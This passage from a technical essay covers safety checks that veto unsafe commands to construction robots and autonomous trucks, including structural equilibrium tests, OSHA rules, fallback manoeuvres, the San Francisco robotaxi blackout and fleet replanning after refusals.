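Here $n_k$ is the force with which the two surfaces push against each other, $t_k$ is the friction along them and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A dry contact cannot pull, so $n_k$ cannot be negative. The friction limit accounts for sliding. For example, a block on a 10-degree slope needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.18 to stay in place. If no set of forces meets all the conditions, the structure cannot stand, and the safety layer refuses the step.

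Suppose the robot in the running example is about to place a small concrete beam, 4 metres long, with a mass of 500 kilograms. The only support in place is a wide one, and the beam would overhang it by 2.2 metres. The beam's centre of gravity is 2 metres from either end, so it would be 0.2 metres past the edge of the support. The beam weighs 500 × 9.81 = 4,905 newtons, which gives an overturning moment about the edge of

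$$4{,}905 \times 0.2 = 981 \text{ N·m}.$$

The support can push up only on the 1.8 metres of beam that rest on it. Any push inside the edge tips the beam further, and a push exactly at the edge has no turning effect. No set of contact forces can therefore balance the beam, so the robot must not let go.

A prop or a clamp can make the step safe. A prop under the outer end acts 2.2 metres from the edge, so it has to push up with at least 981 / 2.2 ≈ 446 newtons. A clamp on the inner end acts 1.8 metres from the edge, so it has to hold the beam down with at least 981 / 1.8 = 545 newtons. These forces equal the weights of about 45 and 56 kilograms, a small fraction of the beam's weight.

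A second robot could supply either force. The safety layer can refuse the command when the robot is alone and allow it when a second robot confirms that it is holding the beam. The second robot has to stay until a permanent support is in place, and the safety layer must test its departure like any other build step. The second robot also needs a suitable fallback in case it has to stop while holding the load, which the next section covers. Wilcock and Iuorio describe earlier projects in which a second arm or a person held the structure in this way. A second arm adds cost and makes movements harder to plan, while working with a person tends to let small errors build up.

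The support also carries less load with the prop (4,905 − 446 = 4,459 newtons) than with the clamp (5,450 newtons). When either the prop or the clamp applies only its minimum force, the whole load presses on the edge of the support, where concrete can chip. If the prop pushes up with 1,000 newtons, the centre of pressure moves about 0.31 metres in from the edge, which leaves some room for error.

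A rigid-block equilibrium check can also pass a structure that would fall. For example, a block that touches two fixed walls but isn't wedged between them would slide down. The equations can still balance its weight by including friction from the walls pressing on it, even though nothing makes them press. Coupled rigid-block analysis, which Wilcock and Iuorio use on half-built panel shells, also includes small movements between the blocks, so it can rule out contact forces and friction where surfaces have moved apart.

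### What brick experiments show

*StableLego* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adapts rigid-block equilibrium to toy bricks. The studs grip whatever is above them, so the contacts can pull as well as push, up to a limit the researchers measured as 0.98 newtons at each contact point.

Earlier programs required perfect balance and gave no answer when it was impossible. Liu and colleagues instead look for the forces that leave the least imbalance:

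$$\min_F \sum_i \big(|\text{net force}_i| + |\text{net moment}_i| + \text{small penalties for friction}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over all the bricks. If every brick balances and no contact needs more friction than the studs can give, the structure is stable. If not, the result shows which bricks fail. A safety layer could use this to tell the planner where the fault is when it refuses a step.

Liu and colleagues tested the analysis on real brick structures. They held up six hand-designed structures while building them, then let go. Four stood and two collapsed, as the analysis had predicted, and the collapses began where it said they would. They also put a 200-gram weight on two sets of brick stairs. The analysis correctly predicted that the three-level stairs would hold and the four-level stairs would break, and it identified the weakest point.

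They then generated brick versions of more than 50,000 objects in 55 categories and analysed them all. An earlier method could handle only about a third of these, because it failed on designs where some bricks had no connection to the ground. The new analysis took less than a second for structures of fewer than 300 bricks and several seconds for larger ones. A robot that takes minutes to lift a beam could wait that long, although a model of a real building would contain many more kinds of connection.

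Liu and colleagues built only a small selection of the structures in the dataset and labeled the stability of the rest using their own analysis. They give no overall accuracy rate. A new program could therefore agree with every label and still misjudge the stability of real brick structures.

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, used the same analysis in BrickGPT, a language model that designs structures one brick at a time. They didn't test after every brick because each check took about 0.35 seconds for a typical structure of fewer than 200 bricks, which would have made the design process slow. They also found that testing at each step would have ruled out many designs that are unstable when half-built but stable when complete.

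BrickGPT tests the complete design. If it is unstable, the program removes the first unstable brick and all bricks added after it, then continues the design from there. In a trial with 250 text prompts, this rollback raised the share of stable designs from 24.0% to 98.8%. The median design needed two rollbacks and took about 41 seconds.

That approach suits a design program but would be dangerous in a safety layer. Someone building a toy can hold it steady until the next brick locks it in place, but a concrete beam has to be safe when the robot lets go. The 98.8% figure covers only finished designs, and it comes from the same analysis that triggered the rollbacks, so it is weak evidence that the analysis itself is correct.

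### Adding props and changing the order

Sznaier Camps and colleagues add props to the plan to support unstable stages. They replayed the build sequences in BrickGPT's training data, applied the support-polygon test to each brick as it went in, and added the fewest props that would make every step pass. They then trained ScaffoldM3C on the new sequences. It develops 20 possible plans in parallel and favours the more promising ones as it goes.

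They compared it with two versions of BrickGPT on 479 text prompts, all without rollback and all under the support-polygon test.

| Model | Props per plan | Average share of blocks stable when placed | Plans stable at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT | 0 | 76% | 3.1% |
| BrickGPT, retrained to place props | 42 | 92% | 11.5% |
| ScaffoldM3C | 29 | 83% | 26.7% |

The retrained BrickGPT did best on individual blocks but much worse than ScaffoldM3C on whole plans. Sznaier Camps and colleagues explain that props are stable on their own, so a model that places many of them, even in useless positions, gets a high average. On a building site, the whole-plan result is the important one, since a single unstable step can bring down everything built so far.

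The test is deliberately cautious because it ignores the grip of the studs. Many of the rejected plans might have worked with real toy bricks, and some of the props were probably unnecessary. The results would be more accurate for dry blocks. Nearly three-quarters of ScaffoldM3C's plans contained at least one step that failed the test. The model does not run the test while it plans, so a robot would need a separate check. For a demonstration, the researchers kept sampling until they found feasible plans, and a robot arm then built a boat, a car and a bookshelf from 45, 86 and 89 blocks.

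Sometimes a different order makes a prop unnecessary, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of panels. Ten panels can go up in 3,628,800 orders, and 20 panels in more than two billion billion. Finding a stable order is also NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Wilcock and Iuorio's software finds a building order by working backwards from the finished shell. It repeatedly removes a panel that can slide out without hitting its neighbours, then reverses the sequence. For one design, removing the loosest panel each time was enough. Other designs led to dead ends in which the remaining panels locked each other in place, and the software found an order sooner when it chose some panels at random. The search checks only that the panels can move into position, so each stage still needs an equilibrium test.

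*Learning to Build* (Wang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed plan. The robot receives a set of points the structure must reach, obstacles it must avoid, and square and trapezoidal blocks to build with. Before each step, software lists the possible placements and removes those that would cause a collision or fail rigid-block equilibrium. A neural network then chooses from the rest. Because this check comes before the command, the robot has nothing to refuse as long as the check is correct. After each placement, a camera measures where the block ended up, and the software uses that position to make the next list.

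In simulation the network solved all 15 tasks. A real robot arm made 24 attempts at 14 of the tasks and completed 12 of them. Six failures came from one long task in which small placement errors added up, and four came from a task in which the gripper could not place a block without hitting something. In the other two failures, the structure fell even though it had passed the equilibrium test.

In both of those failures, the test approved a step it should have vetoed. The test gives only a yes or no, so a structure that barely balances gets the same result as one that could withstand a hard knock. Wang and colleagues did not attempt the fifteenth task because they judged its structure too close to collapse, although the test had approved it too. The robot's placement errors averaged 1% to 4% of the size of a block and never exceeded 9%. All the structures were flat arrangements of 3D-printed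 blocks on a table, so wind and soft ground could not disturb them.

### What the models leave out

Unlike rigid blocks, real beams and columns bend, crack and crush. The finite element method divides each part into many small pieces and calculates how far each piece moves and how much stress it carries. *FEM-based real-time task planning for robotic construction simulation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this method to robot control. The researchers define the construction procedure in a building information model, a digital record of a building's parts. A converter turns the structure into a finite-element model, and software checks it against the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. If the structure passes, the framework sends the work to the robot's control software.

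Xu and colleagues demonstrated the framework in one case study, which shows that the parts can work together but not how often the check would be wrong on a building site. The converter also depends on the building record, so if the record lists a support that is missing on site, the finite-element model would still include it.

Materials and connections change while a building goes up. Concrete takes days or weeks to reach its design strength, and longer in cold weather, so a model that uses the final figure may approve a load that a column poured yesterday can't yet carry. A steel frame is similarly weak before the crew tightens its bolts, because a rectangular frame can fold sideways if its corners turn freely, however strong its beams are. A safety layer therefore has to model the current strength of the concrete and the current state of each connection.

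Wind can knock over something that balances in still air. Suppose a robot stands a concrete wall panel on its edge, 3 metres tall and 15 centimetres thick. Each metre of the panel's length weighs about 10,600 newtons, and that weight resists tipping with a moment of about 795 newton-metres. Under ordinary assumptions about wind pressure, a gust of about 35 mph is enough to tip the panel over.

The robot's own weight also matters if it travels on what it builds. If the 4-metre beam overhangs its support by only 1.7 metres, its centre of gravity is 0.3 metres inside the edge, so it is stable by itself and resists tipping with a moment of about 1,470 newton-metres. A 100-kilogram robot driving out along the beam will tip it after passing 1.5 metres beyond the edge. The check therefore has to include the robot's position throughout the step as well as the beam's final position. When several robots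 share one floor, the fleet planner also has to add up their loads.

### Margins and false vetoes

Engineers allow for unknowns by requiring more than bare equilibrium. For loss of balance, the basic Eurocode recommends multiplying the permanent weight that tips a structure by 1.1 and the permanent weight that steadies it by 0.9. For a 4-metre beam with an overhang of $a$, the condition is

$$1.1 \times \frac{a^2}{2} \le 0.9 \times \frac{(4-a)^2}{2},$$

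which gives a maximum overhang of about 1.90 metres. Without the factors, the limit would be 2 metres.

A fleet operator could also calculate a margin from a robot's measured errors. Suppose the planner orders an overhang of 1.95 metres, which puts the beam's centre of gravity 5 centimetres inside the edge. The robot's placement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres, and so does the position of the centre of gravity within the beam, because no casting is perfectly even. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is

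$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ cm}.$$

If they also follow a normal distribution, the centre of gravity has about a 0.9% chance of ending up past the edge. A robot that always refuses this command will make a false veto about 99 times in 100. Refusing may still be right. If a fallen beam is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the robot should refuse at any risk above about 0.1%, according to the formula in the section on traffic law for weighing the two kinds of error.

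The planner can avoid most of those delays if the safety layer reports how much margin is missing. Moving the beam 2 centimetres further onto its support cuts the risk to about 0.05%, which is low enough for the robot to accept the order. The calculation does not cover gross errors, such as an unrecorded heavy steel plate cast into one end of the beam. Fixed margins like those in the Eurocode give some protection against these errors, but they also make the robot refuse a few more sound steps.

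A planner can also aim for strength from the start. *Stability-Based Sequence Planning for Robotic Dry-Stacking of Natural Stones* (2023) describes a test in which several copies of a loose-stone wall were built from one plan and loaded until they collapsed. Simulated strength predicted the strength of the real walls, though the physical comparison covered only that plan. Planning for strength at every stage produced more stable structures, and stronger walls were easier for a robot to build because they tolerated more placement error. If the same holds for larger structures, a planner that prefers strong steps should lead to fewer missed vetoes and fewer false ones.

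### Measuring the structure directly

A robot can measure some forces instead of calculating them. Research on this began with robots that climb on what they build. Melenbrink, Michalatos and colleagues observed in *Using Local Force Measurements to Guide Construction by Distributed Climbing Robots* (2017) that earlier work on robotic assembly had generally ignored the forces on the structure.

In *Local force cues for strength and stability*, Melenbrink and Werfel (2018) simulated robots extending a flat frame of struts across a gap from one side, with no central planner or fixed design. Before moving onto a strut, a robot used the forces measured at the joint to judge whether its weight might break the frame. Readings at the place where the robots collected new struts showed when the frame needed a counterweight to stop it toppling into the gap. Robots with these readings built much longer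 overhangs than robots without them, on both flat and rough ground. Melenbrink, Kassabian and colleagues (2017) also demonstrated the force sensing and a climbing robot in hardware. A thesis, *Force Aware Self Assembly of Bridges by a Swarm of Autonomous Robots*, applied force readings to robots that form a bridge out of their own bodies.

A robot placing a beam could use a similar test before letting go. Suppose it holds the outer end of the beam with the 2.2-metre overhang. It lowers the beam until the inner part rests on the support, then slowly reduces its lift. If the beam could balance on its own, the load on the gripper would fall to zero while the beam stayed level. In this case the beam starts to tilt when the lift drops below 446 newtons, so the robot takes up the load again and refuses to release the beam. The test adds time to every lift, and a badly calibrated force sensor would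 cause false vetoes.

An equilibrium test should use the measured positions of the parts, because a sagging structure carries its loads differently from the one in the drawings. Wilcock and Iuorio tested their method on a small timber shell, with one camera on a tripod and another on the robot's gripper. The half-built shell sagged so much that the arm could not insert new panels by following the design alone. The arm succeeded when the cameras tracked the panels' real positions from coded tags engraved on them.

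### Turning site rules into checks

For some build steps, the law sets a condition that a safety layer can check without fully analyzing the forces. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes its construction rules in Title 29, Part 1926 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules bind employers, whose duties a later section covers, but software can check a command against many of them.

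| Section | Requirement | Check before the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1926.752 | Before steel goes up, the concrete under it must reach 75% of its design strength, or enough strength for the loads during erection | Is there a written notice, based on tests of field-cured samples, for this concrete? |
| 1926.754(a) | The structure must remain stable throughout steel erection | Does every state during and after the step pass the equilibrium test with its margin? |
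| 1926.754(b) | No more than four floors or 48 feet, whichever is less, of unfinished bolting or welding above the foundation or the highest permanently secured floor, unless the design keeps the structure sound | Would this step exceed the limit? |
| 1926.756 | The hoist must hold a solid steel beam until each connection has at least two wrench-tight bolts | Do the tool's records confirm the bolts at both ends? |
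| 1926.704 | Precast concrete walls and frames need adequate support until their permanent connections are complete | Are all the required supports in place? |

Suppose a robot has to set a steel beam on concrete with a design strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The 75% threshold is 3,000 psi. If the latest samples broke at 2,800 psi, the robot should refuse, even if a model based on the design strength shows that the beam would balance. It can accept the command if an engineer has established that 2,800 psi is enough for the loads during erection. Temperature sensors in the concrete can give an earlier estimate of its strength, but the rule requires tests of samples that cured on site.

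The general duty to keep the structure stable is harder to automate because it sets no numerical limit. An equilibrium test with a margin is a reasonable substitute, but someone has to choose the margin and the loads it covers. The building in the running example is concrete, so the rule on precast concrete applies instead of the steel rules. If a robot released the beam with one support missing, the beam would be unbalanced and would lack the support that rule requires.

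For an excavator, a build step may be a single bucketful of soil. Section 1926.652 requires employers to protect workers in an excavation from cave-ins. It makes exceptions for stable rock and for excavations less than 5 feet deep in which a competent person, someone able to recognise hazards and authorised to correct them, finds no sign of a possible cave-in. Employers can brace the walls, shield the workers with a trench box or slope the sides back. For excavations up to 20 feet deep, OSHA's standard slopes are no steeper than these:

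| Ground | Feet back for each foot of depth | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rock | 0 | 90° |
| Type A, such as stiff clay | 0.75 | 53° |
| Type B, such as silt | 1 | 45° |
| Type C, such as sand or soil with water seeping out | 1.5 | 34° |

A trench 8 feet deep and 3 feet wide at the bottom in Type C soil needs 12 feet of slope on each side, which makes it 27 feet wide at the top. If a footing stands 10 feet from the trench's bottom edge, the slope would remove ground from beneath the footing. Section 1926.651 generally forbids digging below the base of a footing where that could endanger workers, unless the employer supports the structure, the ground is stable rock or an engineer approves the work. The safety layer should therefore refuse the sloped trench. A braced trench would need less room, though an engineer might still have to approve digging that deep so close to the footing.

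Soil type can change during the day. If water starts to seep from the sides, Type B soil becomes Type C and needs a gentler slope. A camera may detect the water, but OSHA's method also relies on a competent person testing the soil by hand or with simple instruments. Where workers may be exposed, that person must also inspect the excavation before work starts and after every rainstorm. The excavator can check that someone has inspected the site since the last rain and that its next scoop won't make the sides steeper than the approved slope.

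These slope rules protect people in the excavation, so they may not apply to a trench that only machines will use. The safety layer therefore needs data on whether anyone is due to enter. A check made before digging won't protect a worker who later climbs into a steep trench planned as machine-only, for example to inspect a pipe, so the site also needs a separate check at the point of entry.

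## What a machine does after it refuses

A truck may be travelling at 60 mph in heavy traffic when it refuses a command, and a robot may be holding half a tonne of concrete. The refusal is therefore only as safe as the fallback, the action that replaces the refused command. In Tsai and Hariri's simulation, some vehicles failed even after the monitor had started the fallback.

The law gives little guidance on choosing a fallback. Texas law requires a driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where to stop, so on a literal reading a truck stopped in a traffic lane could qualify. But a truck that has refused a route usually has working steering, brakes and sensors, so it can look for a safer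 place to stop.

### Five fallbacks for a truck

A truck in good working order should generally take the first of these options that is available.

| Fallback | Time and space needed | What the truck has to establish | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the last lawful route | None beyond the normal trip | The route is still open and legal for today's load | The planner had a good reason for the change |
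| Take a checked alternative | Time to test the route before the next junction | Limits on every segment | The data for the new route are also wrong |
| Leave the road | A yard, truck stop or lay-by within reach | A free space long enough for the truck | The space is full when the truck arrives |
| Stop on the shoulder | Room to slow down and move over | The shoulder is clear, firm and wide enough | Passing traffic hits the truck |
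| Stop in the lane | Braking distance | Its own speed and the traffic behind | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |

The first option applies when the planner changes a route during the trip. If the heavy truck is already on the longer road when it receives an order to switch to the short one, it can refuse and carry on. It should also request the reason for the change, because a crash ahead may have closed the longer road.

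An alternative route has to pass the same tests as any other route, and the truck may reach the next junction before the tests are complete. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's rules from January, addresses this problem for detours. If a detour conflicts with the legal limits on height, length or weight, the manufacturer must ensure that the truck can park legally while someone confirms that the truck can legally and physically take the detour. Nobody may choose an alternative using only consumer maps such as Google Maps, which do not show where each type of truck may go.

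A truck that stops on the shoulder has little room for error. Trucks on US highways are allowed to be 8.5 feet wide, and the right shoulder of an Interstate is normally at least 10 feet wide. A truck of that width, perfectly placed on a 10-foot shoulder, has 18 inches to spare. On a 6-foot shoulder, it would stick out 2.5 feet into the lane.

The best order of options can also depend on where the machine is. For a truck full of concrete beams, a lane on an empty site road is a better stopping place than a soft verge. Stopping on a shoulder just beyond the crest of a hill may be worse than driving on slowly to the next exit.

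A truck with a fault has fewer choices. The delivery-van system that Aniculaesei and colleagues developed has four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving and emergency stop. The van moves to a more restricted mode if an obstacle enters the zone it has to keep clear, or if its camera image becomes too blurred to trust. In one example, a car with its hazard lights on partly blocks a highway lane. A remote operator slows the automated vehicle while it passes, then restores full autonomy. The design assumes a fast network with little delay, so a truck that loses its signal must still be able to stop by itself.

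### Why the depot is the best place to refuse

If the heavy truck refuses the short road before it leaves the casting yard, it waits a few minutes for a new route. It then takes the longer road, which it would have had to take anyway.

Now suppose that it discovers the problem on the way. The last turn-off is 300 metres before the bridge, and the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second. With a reaction time of one second and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs

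$$20 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 2} = 120 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If its camera reads the weight limit from 150 metres away, the truck can stop before the bridge, but it has already passed the turn-off by 150 metres. It then has to reverse along a public road or block the lane until help arrives. To take the turn-off at 8 metres per second, it would have had to start responding about 104 metres before the junction, or more than 400 metres from the bridge.

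An early refusal also does less harm when it is wrong, so the safety layer can be stricter. Suppose that sending an overweight truck across the bridge is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait at the depot, and an unnecessary stop at the bridge is 50 times as bad as that wait. Under the formula in the section on traffic law, the truck should refuse at the depot if the chance of a violation is above 0.1%, but at the bridge only if it is above about 4.8%.

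The best places to repeat the check during the trip are just before the last turn-offs, while the truck still has a choice.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when hundreds use it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and in traffic lanes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) compiles the details for a state regulator.

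Waymo disclosed that 829 of its vehicles were operating in the outage area that day. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted at least 63 manual retrievals.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Waymo also described a problem with its own fallback, in a passage from the same account quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed.

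A backlog of requests to remote assistants can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40. If a blackout raises requests from the usual 10 a minute to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

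The delays also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, even though the city had twice messaged companies to avoid the area.

Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm, but the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 pm. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Cars in gridlock may have had nowhere to pull over. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

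Waymo's software update was meant to let its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then make fewer requests, but a person also checks fewer of their decisions.

The blackout is strong evidence that a single event can stop many vehicles and overwhelm the people responsible for getting them moving. It involved cars that had accepted their routes and were hesitating at junctions, so it is not evidence about trucks or about refusing routes. A truck fleet could have the same problem if a faulty map update made every truck refuse the same bridge on one morning. Trucks still at the depot would do little harm, but those on the road would all need somewhere to stop.

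### What California counts as a bad stop

California's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to report vehicle immobilisations. According to the California Assembly, an immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must give the road's speed limit, how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle, and what staff tried first. It must also state whether the vehicle obstructed an emergency response and whether several of the manufacturer's vehicles became stuck at once.

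Under this definition, only about 63 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would have counted. A vehicle that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after advice from a remote assistant does not count, because giving advice is not remote driving. A truck stopped on the shoulder does not count either. The reports will include the worst fallbacks but omit many shorter ones that still held up traffic.

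A separate rule requires manufacturers to report hard braking by automated vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. At a rate just above 5, the vehicle has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to lose that much speed. The report gives the location, the type of object that triggered the braking and the loss of speed.

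This threshold suits cars better than trucks. If a loaded truck can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it can make a full emergency stop without triggering a report. The braking rule applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so the reports end when a company moves its fleet to a deployment permit. An operator that wants to know how often false vetoes cause hard braking will have to keep its own records, with a lower threshold for trucks.

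### Warning traffic about a stopped truck

A truck with an empty cab cannot put out the warning devices, usually reflective triangles, that a human driver must place within ten minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder. The driver puts one about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead.

Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety regulator, to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Their request also covered other "similarly situated companies" and "variants" of the beacons, and FMCSA (2024) denied it. The agency found that the exemption lacked the monitoring controls needed for highway safety, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after receiving a temporary waiver.

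In October 2026 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption, which runs until 7 October 2031. It applies to Aurora and other companies whose trucks can drive without a human within their operational design domain. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's application, describes the trucks' beacons as flashing amber lights mounted high on each side of the cab.

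Beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, the wind cannot blow them away, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set them up. Aurora reported that 34 trucks used them under the waiver from October 2025 to January 2026, over more than 500,000 miles, with no malfunctions and no collisions while the beacons were in use.

The mileage makes this record sound stronger than it is, because the beacons were active for less than 10 hours. If crashes happen at random at a rate of $r$ per hour of beacon use, the chance of seeing none in 10 hours is $e^{-10r}$. That chance is still about 5% when $r$ is 0.3, so the record cannot confidently rule out a rate as high as one crash every three or four hours, or show whether beacons are as safe as triangles. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, one that Waymo sponsored and one of Aurora's own.

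FMCSA received more than 400 comments on the application. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, argued that the research did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather and failures. It also asked how beacons would work if a truck was lying on its side or its lights had failed. FMCSA replied that triangles can also fall over, and that drivers can misplace them or be too badly injured to set them out. It had no data indicating that beacons fail more often. The reply reasonably answers the claim that triangles are always reliable, but a lack of data does not show that beacons are as safe as triangles.

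The objection about hills and curves is stronger. At 65 mph, a triangle 100 feet behind a truck gives an approaching driver only about one second of extra warning, and on a straight road the driver may see a high beacon long before that. But near a bend or the crest of a hill, the ordinary rule puts the triangle up to 500 feet away, where drivers can see it before they can see the truck or a beacon on its cab. A driverless truck should therefore avoid stopping just past a bend or crest whenever it can choose.

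A cargo-van driver has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. Land Line reported that the court refused on 5 October to suspend them while it considered the case, and that the driver asked it to reconsider the same day.

### A robot may be holding the structure up

A truck that has stopped safely can usually stay where it is for a while, but a construction robot that stops may be the only thing keeping a beam in place. In the previous section's example, the robot must keep pushing up on the beam's outer end with at least 446 newtons, or the beam will fall.

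An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a held beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its motors at once | Only brakes and a mechanical grip hold the beam |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then cuts power | The beam stops smoothly, then depends on brakes and grip |
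| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps power on | The motors can keep holding the beam and adjust to small movements |

Category 2 suits most vetoes, because the robot is working properly and only the command is bad. Its motors can respond if a support settles slightly, and it can lower the beam later. But holding the beam uses energy and depends on a working controller. If the batteries can hold the beam for two hours and the crew needs three to build the second support, the robot will need help before the support is ready.

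Cutting the power is better if the controller is faulty and might move the arm unexpectedly. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so pressing the red button always ends with the motors unpowered. A robot that lifts beams therefore needs brakes that close and a gripper that stays shut when power is lost. A simple suction gripper could lose its hold as the vacuum leaks away.

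The brakes also have to close quickly. In a tenth of a second, a load in free fall drops about 5 centimetres and reaches a speed of about 1 metre per second. Friction in the arm's gears would reduce the drop, but a heavy beam could still damage an unfinished support. A category 1 stop avoids the drop by bringing the arm to rest and setting the brakes before cutting the power.

### Letting go safely

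The simplest fallback is often to put the beam back on the truck or on firm ground. If the robot can't do that, it needs a safe way to hand over the load. The sequence below is a proposal based on how crews set beams, not a procedure from a robot trial.

1. **Hold the beam.** The robot stops with its power on, measures the load and reports how long it can hold it.
2. **Clear people from the area where the beam could fall.** US rules already forbid anyone to be under precast concrete during lifting unless the work requires it. The area should stay closed until the last step is complete.
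3. **Add temporary support.** A second robot, or a crew working from outside the fall area, puts a prop under the outer end. The floor beneath the prop has to be strong enough too.
4. **Confirm that the load has moved.** The robot gradually reduces its lift, as in the release test in the previous section, and also checks that the prop does not sink.
5. **Release the beam.** The robot opens its gripper only when it carries no load, then backs away without touching the beam.

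The fourth step needs more than one measurement. When the gripper reads zero, a sensor on the prop should read at least 446 newtons, since a smaller force could not keep this beam up. If the prop sensor reads only 200 newtons, either a sensor is wrong or something else is carrying part of the load. Either way, the robot should take up the load again and call a person.

### A fallback at every later point

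Trucks and robots can use the same general rule: accept a command only if a safe fallback will exist at every point until the command is complete. Let $x_0$ be the machine's present state and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the states it will pass through. Let $F$ be the set of states from which at least one fallback leads safely to somewhere the machine can stay. The rule is then

$$x_k \in F \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

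The machine starts in a state with a safe fallback. If it moves only to states that also have one, it can abandon the command at any point without becoming trapped. If one state along the way has no safe fallback, a fault there could leave the machine with only dangerous choices.

This rule would stop the heavy truck at the last turn-off before the bridge if the road beyond that turn-off had nowhere safe to stop. It also covers cases where the safest fallback is to keep going. A truck should never stop on a railway crossing, so before entering one it needs clear road on the far side for its whole length plus a margin, which means more than 21 metres for a 70-foot truck. The rule can also show what preparation a construction task is missing. A robot cutting through an old column may reach a point where neither stopping nor continuing is safe, so the crew has to install a prop before the first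 cut.

A safe fallback can still carry some risk. On a mile of highway without a shoulder, every possible stop has some danger, and a rule that allowed only risk-free stops would keep the truck in the yard. The operator has to decide how much risk a fallback may carry and compare it with the risk of longer routes.

A machine can also lose its fallback after it accepts a command. A broken-down car may occupy the shoulder that a truck was relying on. On a building site, a robot may plan to return a beam to the delivery truck if something goes wrong, but the truck may receive an order to leave while the beam is in the air. The robot's command was safe when the robot accepted it, and the truck's command is lawful, but following both leaves the robot unable to return the beam. The truck has to wait until the beam is secure.

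The rule can fail even when every machine applies it correctly. Suppose 20 trucks are on the same road, and each has the same three-space lay-by as its planned stopping place. Each truck passes the test on its own, but if a sudden closure makes them all refuse to go on, 17 have nowhere to stop. No truck can prevent this by checking only its own route, so the fleet planner has to track which trucks plan to use which spaces.

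## How refusals change the fleet's plan

When a truck refuses its route, the beams on board still have to reach the site. The fleet planner can ignore the refusal and keep the rest of its plan, count the refusal as a penalty when it scores future plans, or rule out the refused command for as long as the reason for the refusal applies.

### Two trucks and one weak bridge

Suppose trucks A and B each have to bring a load from the casting yard. Two routes lead to the site, and each ends at its own gate with a single unloading bay, so the planner can send only one truck by each route. The trips take these times, in minutes:

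| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 60 | 90 |
| Truck B | 70 | 80 |

The fastest plan sends A by route 1 and B by route 2, for a total of 140 minutes. But route 1 crosses a bridge that is too weak for A's load, so A refuses. B is lighter and may cross.

If the planner ignores the veto, B keeps route 2 and the bay at the end of it. A has to detour to the other gate, which takes 130 minutes, and the total rises to 210 minutes. If the planner instead replans both trucks' routes, it can send A by route 2 and B by route 1, for a total of 160 minutes. The refusal then adds 20 minutes instead of 70. Truck A could not have arranged this alone, because it cannot change B's route.

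Whether a penalty works depends on its size. If the planner adds 15 minutes to any plan that sends A by route 1, the original plan scores 155 and still beats 160, so the planner issues the same command and A refuses it again. A penalty above 20 minutes would work that day. If roadworks then added 10 minutes to A's trip on route 2, the penalty would have to be above 30. A penalty large enough to work in every case would effectively prohibit sending A by route 1.

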